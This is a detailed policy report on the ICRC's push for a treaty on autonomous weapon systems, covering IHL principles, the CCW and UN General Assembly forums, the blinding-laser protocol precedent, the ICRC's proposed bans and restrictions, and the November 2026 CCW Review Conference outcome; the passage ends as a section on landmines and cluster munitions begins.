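# The ICRC's position on forums and binding rules for autonomous weapons and military AI

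## The ICRC and the forums where states discuss autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that protects and assists people affected by armed conflict. It also promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight wars and includes the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Since May 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt a new IHL treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention after activation. The treaty would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly asked states to conclude it by 2026. States have discussed the subject mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties' conference in November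 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### Mandate and status

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and has an unusual legal status. According to the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it is an association under the Swiss Civil Code, with 15 to 25 members who choose their successors from among Swiss citizens. It also has international legal personality and a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. Most of its money comes from governments and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies.

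Article 4 of the same statutes lists among the ICRC's roles spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing "any development thereof". The same words appear in Article 5 of the Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which the ICRC (2017) cites as a source of its role. This matters because the ICRC writes its own statutes, whereas states took part in adopting the Movement's, at the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986. The ICRC's work to develop the law is much older than either text. States adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on the ICRC's initiative, and the organisation has urged governments ever since to adapt the law to new means of warfare, according to its *Our mandate and mission*.

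"Prepare" describes the ICRC's role fairly exactly, because treaties on weapons bind states and only states decide on them. The ICRC attends as an observer, so it can speak but cannot vote or block a decision. Dörmann and Maresca (2004) write in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution* that during the CCW talks of the 1990s the ICRC made formal interventions, submitted its own proposals and commented on the drafts of others. Its status differs somewhat from that of campaign groups. The United Nations rules of procedure for the conference that produced the CCW had a separate rule for the ICRC, alongside the one for non-governmental organisations, and the UN General Assembly gave it observer status in 1990.

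### The law and the weapons

Three rules of IHL often come up in discussions of autonomous weapons. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

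All three call for someone to judge a particular attack in its particular circumstances. Autonomous weapons make that difficult because of the order in which things happen. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, the sequence runs as follows:

1. A person activates the weapon.
2. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or a radar signal.
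3. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.
4. If the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. Nobody intervenes between activation and strike.

The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the specific target, and probably will not know in advance what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that users must assess, when they activate the weapon, whether every possible strike would be lawful across the whole area and period in which it is active. This conclusion assumes that an "attack" in the legal sense begins at activation, which the ICRC acknowledges is disputed. Its main reason for this reading is that IHL requires human judgement, which users can no longer exercise after activation.

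An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, with pressure as the sensor reading and a certain weight as the target profile, and the ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The definition also covers the close-in weapon systems that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles, the active protection systems that do the same for armoured vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Many of these have been in service for years. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and a harmful one. The ICRC is worried about the trend towards AI in targeting, swarms, a wider range of targets and more offensive uses.

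A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as its operator chooses the target and the moment of the strike. This is true even if the drone navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, because the definition concerns only two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. The same drone could meet the definition if it had a mode in which it performed both.

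An AI decision-support system is software that advises people on targets or other military decisions but does not itself apply force. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that, at a CCW meeting in November 2024, Palestine blamed the high civilian death toll in Gaza on Israeli AI systems such as Lavender. Israel answered that none of its AI systems chose targets autonomously and that humans identified them. If Israel's description is right, the software is decision support, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it, however much harm its use caused.

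### Three forums

States discuss these questions in three main places, which differ in who takes part and in how much one unwilling government can stop.

| | CCW and its expert group | UN General Assembly and First Committee | REAIM summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | 128 state parties; other states, the ICRC and civil society as observers | All 193 UN members; the ICRC and others as observers | States, companies, academics and civil society |
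| Who decides | The state parties | UN members, one vote each | Each state, for itself |
| Rule | Consensus | Majority vote | Voluntary endorsement |
| What can come out | Reports, political texts, binding protocols | Resolutions, which can start a treaty process | Non-binding texts |

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the CCW itself contains general provisions, such as rules for joining and for adding new agreements, while its protocols contain the bans and restrictions on weapons. Each protocol is a separate binding agreement that each state can choose whether to join. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The most recent dates from 2003. Any party may propose a new protocol at any time, and the parties review the whole convention every five years.

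Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which does not write treaties. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or only a declaration. The group's chair collected the elements in an evolving draft known as the rolling text. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) described the aim of the last sessions as a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's presentation. To adopt a protocol, the parties would still have to agree on a negotiating mandate and then on the text.

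Each of those steps requires consensus. The parties don't vote, and a single objection blocks a decision, though a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Procedural decisions also require consensus. At the November 2024 meeting, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental observers spoke once each, informally, after states had finished their own discussion. At least eleven delegations rejected the condition. The dispute took up most of the first day, and the parties met informally for the rest of the session, as Varella reports. The ICRC's own opportunity to address CCW meetings depends on rules of this kind, so it could also lose out in such disputes.

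At that same meeting, China, France, India, Israel, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that defended the consensus-based CCW as the right or the most appropriate forum. The usual argument is that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons take part in it, and that a treaty they have accepted will constrain them more than one they have stayed out of. Brazil acknowledged this advantage but said that it did not justify indefinite delay. Both points seem sound, but they are hard to reconcile because the powers whose consent would make a protocol valuable can also withhold it without penalty.

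No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopts draft resolutions by a majority of those voting, and the full Assembly then votes on them. More than sixty UN members are outside the CCW, so the Assembly is where they have a say. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats that vote as evidence of broad political support for controls.

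A resolution of this sort does not bind anyone, but it can set up a conference that writes binding rules. The CCW began this way. The Assembly endorsed a recommendation to hold a conference on specific conventional weapons, which met in Geneva in 1979 and 1980, according to a treaty summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. That conference adopted its results by consensus, so starting a process by majority vote does not guarantee that later decisions will be made the same way. The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference negotiating it, and within days the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. States that vote against a treaty remain free not to join it.

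The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) include companies and academics as well as governments, and they cover every kind of military AI, including decision support. A state can endorse a summit text even if others object, but endorsement creates no legal obligation.

### The blinding-laser protocol

The CCW has produced one ban of the kind the ICRC now wants, on a weapon that armies had developed but not yet widely used. Protocol IV, adopted in October 1995, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an account of the negotiations by an ICRC lawyer who took part in them.

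Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons at the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986. Sweden then took it to the First Committee, where it met with indifference. Most governments thought that such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC responded by convening four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to gather evidence on how battlefield lasers damage the eye, how sudden blindness affects a person compared with other war injuries, and whether existing law already forbade such weapons. The experts disagreed on the legal question, but the vast majority favoured a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

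In 1993, France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines, and Sweden pressed until the terms also allowed for a new protocol. In August 1994, the ICRC submitted a draft that would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several states would accept only a ban on blinding with lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but it could block the protocol alone because decisions required consensus.

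So the ICRC campaigned by sending delegates to capitals and working through the national Red Cross societies, and it won over the World Medical Association and veterans' groups. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of the US Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September, about three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it would support negotiations. China also proved willing to negotiate, although it had taken no clear position and its state arms company, Norinco, had just marketed a portable laser for injuring soldiers' eyes.

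Ten states wanted to ban production of blinding laser weapons too, but four objected that this would require verification, so the final text covers only use and transfer. The American delegation wanted to limit the ban to lasers "specifically designed" to blind, which could have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC, an observer without a vote, argued for spelling the phrase out. As a result, the protocol covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". During the conference, the US Army received orders to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme.

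The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield, in a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). This is nearly right, though Doswald-Beck notes that British warships had carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s. The protocol had 111 parties by March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The ICRC also considers the ban to be customary law (*Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference*, 2021).

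The blinding-laser case is an encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, but it is easy to overrate. No army in 1995 depended on blinding lasers, and the United States could give up its programme while keeping the range-finders and target designators it cared about. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, already defend ships and vehicles, and several major powers are investing in more of them. The obstacle in the laser case was also largely a lack of knowledge, which expert meetings can correct.

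Landmines, the main subject of the same review conference, were a closer parallel to autonomous weapons, since armies had them in large numbers and wanted to keep them. The conference, which decided by consensus, agreed only to tighter restrictions in 1996, although some forty governments supported a ban. Canada then invited the willing states to work outside the CCW. Dörmann and Maresca recount that 91 countries negotiated a complete prohibition of anti-personnel mines in Oslo in September 1997, with the ICRC again present as an observer, and that 123 states signed it that December.

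## The rules the ICRC asks for

The ICRC first voiced public concern about autonomous weapons in 2011, and in 2015 it began urging states to agree on international limits. It was open to a treaty, a common policy standard or shared good practice. Over the next few years it suggested types of limits, and in 2020 it published a report on human control with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) announced that it now wanted the limits to be legally binding.

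One reason was that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify and track targets by themselves, and only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine was needed to let them fire by themselves too. Sentry guns at some borders and bases already picked out human targets. As far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise the shot, but manufacturers had offered versions that needed no such authorisation.

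The position consists of three recommendations:

1. States should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. States should prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. States should regulate the design and use of all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits. These concern the type of target (for example, only objects that are military by nature), the duration, area and scale of use, and the situation (for example, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects). People must also be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

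Because of the phrase "designed or used", both bans cover how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. If a unit set a weapon designed to destroy vehicles to target soldiers, that use would break the anti-personnel ban.

### Unpredictable weapons

Customary IHL already forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC counts unpredictable autonomous weapons among these. A commander who cannot tell what will trigger a strike cannot know whether it will hit a soldier or a civilian. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC compares such use to blind firing.

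Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, since its user does not pick the target. The ban is for weapons that are more unpredictable than this. Machine learning can make it very hard to work out why a system reacts as it does, and some systems could keep learning during an attack, changing what triggers a strike. Swarms may behave in ways that none of their members would alone. A commander could at best have probabilities for how a complex swarm will perform, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct the swarm or limit its effects.

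The requirement that people can explain a strike serves a different purpose from the requirement that they can predict it. After a strike, investigators need to know why the weapon hit a particular person or object and whether anyone should be held responsible. Explanation is also needed before a weapon enters service. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and a reviewer can't clear one whose behaviour can't be explained. If learning software later changes how the weapon selects or strikes targets, the state must review it again.

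### Weapons that target people

The legal case against anti-personnel autonomous weapons rests on how quickly and subtly a person's status can change. IHL protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and it protects combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to fire. A white flag is also ambiguous, since Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. These distinctions are hard to build into a target profile, and the person who activated the weapon cannot correct the profile's mistakes from a distance. In a statement on the ICRC website, Peter Maurer,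 then the ICRC's president, asked how anyone would spare injured soldiers if nobody was there to recognise them.

Using many such weapons at once would make this worse. If they could not recognise surrender or injury, they might strike people already out of the fight until no one was left. The ICRC warns that this could amount to denial of quarter, the prohibited practice of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

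The ethical argument is that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. Unlike a person, a weapon cannot bear moral responsibility for killing, recognise the target as a human being, or hold fire when the law would allow a shot, however sophisticated its software.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of legal violations. It does not claim that existing law forbids every use. A sentry gun on a sealed stretch of front with no civilians for miles might be a hard case for the legal argument, although soldiers can surrender there too. The case for banning such uses therefore has to rest on the ethical argument. The ethical argument is also incomplete, because the ban would allow a weapon that matches the profile of a tank, even though that weapon kills the crew by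 the same machine process. The ICRC responds that ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people but are most acute when people are the target.

Drawing the line there is also practical. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines, so a ban would have taken almost nothing away from armed forces. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention also set a precedent by outlawing mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

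### Restrictions on the rest

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are likely to remain military objectives, because a weapon may strike hours after its user last assessed the situation. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. Other objects become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel that houses troops for a week or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and they can quickly lose that status. A weapon that identifies submarines by their sonar signature and shape is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship, but a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit the same model carrying fleeing families.

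The other restrictions limit how much can change between activation and strike. With a shorter mission, a smaller area and fewer strikes, the user has fewer possible outcomes to assess in advance. Keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the chance that a civilian car matches the target profile or that a civilian is standing near a genuine target. Supervision is needed because IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and they can't do that unless they can see what is happening and stop it.

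### One munition, two target profiles

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to destroy air-defence radars. Its seeker detects radar signals and steers the munition into the source of any signal that matches its target profile.

The ban on unpredictable weapons does not apply if the crew know which signals will trigger a dive and how the seeker reacts to decoys and jamming, but it does if they have no idea whether the radar at a nearby civilian airport would also trigger one. Although the strike may kill the radar's operators, the anti-personnel ban does not apply because the target profile describes a radar emission. Military radars are military objectives by nature, so they are permissible targets.

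The remaining rules, which limit use, would require the crew to restrict the search area and flight time, keep the munition away from civilians, and retain a link for calling it off. If the munition has no such link, the ICRC's 2024 proposals would require a mechanism to destroy or neutralise it, backed up by a component that runs out, such as a battery. The usual rules of IHL also apply. When judging proportionality, a commander who launches several munitions in one attack on an air-defence system may weigh each strike's military advantage in light of the whole attack, but must consider the civilian harm that any of the strikes could cause.

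If the army fits the same airframe with a camera and software that recognises people, the anti-personnel ban applies. Limiting the weapon's operating time, using it in an area without civilians or supervising it closely would not make it lawful. If nobody can explain what the software treats as a soldier, the ban on unpredictable weapons also applies. If an operator instead chooses each person to strike, only the ordinary rules on attacks apply. But under the 2024 wording, the army could not develop or stockpile a munition with an autonomous mode designed to attack people, even if it never switched that mode on.

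The anti-personnel ban would not cover a third setting, for trucks, even though trucks have drivers. The target restriction would rule out this setting in most cases, since an ordinary truck is a military objective only while the enemy is using it for military purposes.

### From a position to treaty wording

The 2021 position described what a treaty should achieve. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated 19 March 2024, proposed wording for most of it. Both bans would cover development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. A weapon would count as predictable only if its user could understand, predict and explain how it will function, in particular what will trigger it, and could also predict and limit its effects. The anti-personnel ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity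 or contact", a phrase also used in the landmine treaty, and any others whose target profile represents people. The treaty would also bind armed groups in civil wars and require states to punish violations. The ICRC did not want work on verification to delay the bans, as many weapons treaties have no verification provisions.

The submission treats human control as the principle behind all the rules, but does not insist that the treaty use the term. Campaign groups have asked for more. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) calls for a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, alongside a ban on systems that target people. The ICRC's narrower approach is probably easier to apply, because an inspector or a court can more readily check a target profile or a flight time than judge whether control was "meaningful".

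The ICRC changed some of these restrictions between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 it asked for effective supervision and timely intervention, and in 2024 it asked for them "to the maximum extent feasible" and added the self-destruct rule for weapons that their users cannot recall. The 2024 wording leaves room for weapons that keep working when the enemy jams communications, which is one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons. In 2024 the ICRC also asked users to avoid "concentrations" of civilians. The October 2025 paper returned to the stricter position that users should activate these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

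The 2025 paper is otherwise a legal argument that the rules follow from distinction, proportionality and precautions. It leaves aside ethics, human rights law and the spread of these weapons. It also makes a point that gets little attention elsewhere, which is that the law may require an attacker to use a different available weapon if that weapon would let a person step in and prevent civilian harm.

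### What the rolling text contains

The GGE's rolling text comes close to the ICRC's position on some points and omits others. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, earlier versions included a prohibition on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and duties that apply throughout a weapon's life. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. All of these provisions were provisional until everything was agreed.

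In July 2026 the elements became part of the group's draft report. The ICRC responded in August with its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which it calls the elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and asks states not to weaken them. Paragraph 32 of the draft report would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Other paragraphs require human judgement and control, tests in realistic and changing conditions, and systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These paragraphs give the ICRC much of what it wants on unpredictable weapons, though paragraph 32 covers only their use.

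The draft has no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It also lacks the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, which had been in the rolling text in May and December 2025. The ICRC said these two omissions "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the elements, and it proposed a new paragraph for each. In arguing for the anti-personnel ban, it now also cited risks beyond the battlefield. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or terrorists might acquire them. Its paragraph on the ban covers only development and use, not the production, stockpiling and transfer that the ICRC had listed in 2024.

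The provisions that survived, on unpredictability, largely spell out the existing law on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a government can accept them without giving up anything it believes it is entitled to do. An anti-personnel ban and a limit on targets would go further, because IHL lets armed forces attack enemy soldiers and attack a truck while soldiers are using it. The ICRC wanted these additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

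In December, three months after the GGE adopted its report, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, urged states to "revisit" the anti-personnel ban. The word suggests that the adopted text had not restored the ban. The post is not evidence of the ICRC's own view, because the blog also publishes outside writers. One of them is Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit scholastic who wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people, as he writes in *The machines must not choose who dies*.

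### Objections to the rules

Russia and the United States have both argued in the expert group that existing IHL is sufficient for autonomous weapons. Türkiye was similarly cautious in September 2026, when, according to a United Nations transcript, it was ready to accept the report on the understanding that the elements did not create new legal obligations. The ICRC agrees that existing law constrains all these weapons and already prohibits some. But it argues that states read that law differently, and that without common rules the practice of the most permissive states could weaken the protection people now have. This is a good answer where the dispute is about interpretation, as with unpredictable weapons. It is a weaker argument for the anti-personnel ban, which may forbid attacks that current law permits, so there the ICRC has to persuade governments to accept a new limit.

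Another objection is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The United States made a similar argument in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers. Conroy (2024) reports being told at a briefing for that year's International Conference of the Red Cross that the weapons would be more precise and assess situations faster. The ICRC considers "humans versus machines" the wrong comparison because people use autonomous weapons just as they use other weapons. It asks whether people cause less harm when they choose the specific target or when they let the weapon select it using a target profile. It maintains that autonomy reduces precision because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit and when.

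The comparison is fair, but the ICRC has not shown that it always gives the same result. A munition that reliably recognises tanks might well do less damage in a village than an artillery barrage an officer has aimed at them. The ICRC's better argument is that armies can have the precision without the autonomy by using the same sensors and software to help a person choose the target.

The definition also covers defensive weapons that many navies and armies rely on, so governments that want to protect these weapons have a reason to prefer a narrower one. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, which would exclude any ship's gun that its crew can switch off. The ICRC (2026) answers that its aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision already meets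 most of the proposed restrictions, which the ICRC modelled on such practice. The ICRC also suggests exempting these systems from the restrictions whenever a person operates them manually. But read literally, the October 2025 wording of the rule on civilians would stop a tank crew from switching on their active protection system in an inhabited town, where they might need it most. To allow this, a treaty would need an exception for weapons that intercept incoming fire, or the looser wording of 2024.

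The last difficulty is how to test for unpredictability. In a 2020 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel noted that all autonomous systems are to some degree unpredictable in operation, even when they work properly. The ICRC says much the same, which is why it asks only that people understand the effects "sufficiently" and can predict them "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It gives no error rate or number of trials, but IHL doesn't put a figure on "excessive" civilian harm either, and states would have to test these weapons for their legal reviews anyway. It is harder to decide what counts as explaining a system built on machine learning. If users must be able to trace why a neural network classified an object as a tank, few current systems would pass. If extensive tests showing what the system will and won't strike are enough, many could pass, and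 the ban would mainly affect weapons that keep learning in the field or that nobody has tested in conditions like those of the attack.

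## Where the ICRC wants a treaty negotiated

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, published their first joint appeal on autonomous weapons on 5 October 2023. In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they asked world leaders to start negotiating a legally binding instrument and to finish by 2026. They did not say where the negotiations should take place, so either a CCW protocol or a treaty that willing states wrote among themselves would have met the request. They noted that states had discussed the subject in the Human Rights Council, under the CCW and at the General Assembly, and said that this had laid the foundation for new rules.

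The appeal largely followed the ICRC's own recommendations, but it added the security argument that autonomous weapons may make governments readier to go to war because they seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. It was also stricter about machine learning. In *Autonomous weapons* (May 2023), the ICRC had said that its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would "perhaps" cover all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. Five months later, Guterres and Spoljaric called such control "an unacceptably dangerous proposition" and described machine learning as software that "writes itself". That description is loose, because developers usually train a model and then freeze it before it enters service. The ICRC's 2024 treaty wording returned to the test of whether users can predict and explain what a weapon does.

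### Forum and deadline in the ICRC's statements

At the CCW's previous Review Conference, in December 2021, the ICRC had asked for a GGE mandate that would lead to binding rules. It found the direction of the resulting mandate unclear but kept working with the group. In *Autonomous weapons* (2022), a statement for the GGE's March session, it argued that eight years of CCW talks suggested non-binding measures alone would not be an effective or timely response. It also recalled that the CCW's parties had restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and that a majority of states had then banned anti-personnel mines in another treaty. The ICRC did not propose following the same steps for autonomous weapons, though delegates probably knew that the other treaty was negotiated outside the CCW.

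The group's July session disappointed the ICRC. In a second statement titled *Autonomous weapons* (2022), it asked for "immediate, concrete steps at the international level" towards treaty negotiations, again without naming a forum. In its May 2023 statement, the ICRC offered to support states "in all efforts to this end". It also welcomed activity outside the CCW, including the first REAIM summit and a call by 32 Latin American and Caribbean states for a treaty.

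The 2026 deadline soon became hard to meet. In November 2023, about six weeks after the joint appeal, the CCW's parties gave the GGE until the 2026 Review Conference to formulate only the elements of an instrument, with negotiations to follow. A CCW protocol could therefore be ready in time only if the group finished early. The ICRC (2024) told the group in March 2024 that its long timeline "cannot foster complacency". Two months later, in the Swissinfo interview *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds was still optimistic about a treaty by 2026. Realistically, only a process outside the CCW could have met the deadline, and the ICRC did not propose one.

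The ICRC came closest to choosing a forum on 12 May 2025, when Spoljaric addressed informal UN consultations on autonomous weapons. In *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), she encouraged states to think about how to move forward "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings". She asked them to start negotiations but gave no date for finishing them.

From then on, the ICRC directed its requests mainly at the CCW. In a November 2025 working paper, the ICRC (2025) urged the parties to begin negotiations "as soon as possible in 2026". It submitted a paper instead of giving a speech because the annual meeting had no general debate. The whole meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The ICRC was more specific in June 2026, when its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*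 called on states to use the Review Conference that November "to launch negotiations on a new Protocol".

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They wrote that negotiations "must begin now" and that the Review Conference offered "the clearest path available" for states to decide on them. They also warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. Larson (2026) reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that experts knew of no confirmed case at the time of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

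States were originally supposed to finish a treaty by 2026, but that became the year they were supposed to start negotiating one. The renewed appeal recalls the 2023 request but leaves out its deadline. In its August working paper to the GGE, the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027. In November, an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations rather than for finishing a treaty.

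### General Assembly votes as pressure

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Austria and 43 co-sponsors had tabled the draft. 164 states supported it, while India and Russia voted against it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views for a report. A year later, another resolution set up the consultations at which Spoljaric spoke.

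The ICRC uses these votes to press the CCW's parties. In March 2024 it began its statement to the GGE by pointing to the 164 votes as evidence of momentum. In its June 2026 paper, it asked the First Committee to pass a resolution reaffirming that negotiations were urgent, and the Review Conference to launch them. It did not ask the Assembly to set up the negotiations itself.

In the First Committee vote on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Review Conference, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This very large majority was about the same size as in 2023, so it is better evidence of lasting support than of growing support.

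Support for negotiations grew inside the CCW. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states at the end of 2025 that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026 the figure was 76, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's 128 parties. Some of the supporters have large arms industries. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden were among the 44 states that backed a working paper from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025).

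However, a majority has no formal weight under the consensus rule, and several opponents were very active in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 states that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

### The Seventh Review Conference

A preparatory meeting in September 2026 already had trouble over procedure. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations spoke within their specialisms and made no accusations against states. Russia said the decision on the rules would be void if they did otherwise, according to a transcript of the meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, repeated the joint appeal's phrase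 "clearest path available" in a video message.

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year.

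On the first day, Russia delayed proceedings by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties will spend two years, until 2028, "elaborating" an instrument, but have not decided whether it will be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, among others.

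The compromise's timing is closer to the ICRC's request than to the American proposal. The compromise leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, as the GGE's previous mandate did. The change from formulating elements to elaborating an instrument is some progress, since diplomats often use "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty. But the GGE already had a mandate to "elaborate measures" in 2022, when the ICRC found its conclusions inadequate.

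The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that states would now have to work out which weapons IHL could ban and which they should regulate. This matches the two-part structure the ICRC proposes. If the bans cover only weapons that are already unlawful, though, they may not include anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not produced a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". On 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) argued at the UN Security Council that every weapon and method of war must stay within human control. The Council is unlikely to produce the treaty because Russia and the United States each have a veto.

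### Landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW after failing to agree on one within it. The first was the 1997 landmine treaty, and the second was the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area.
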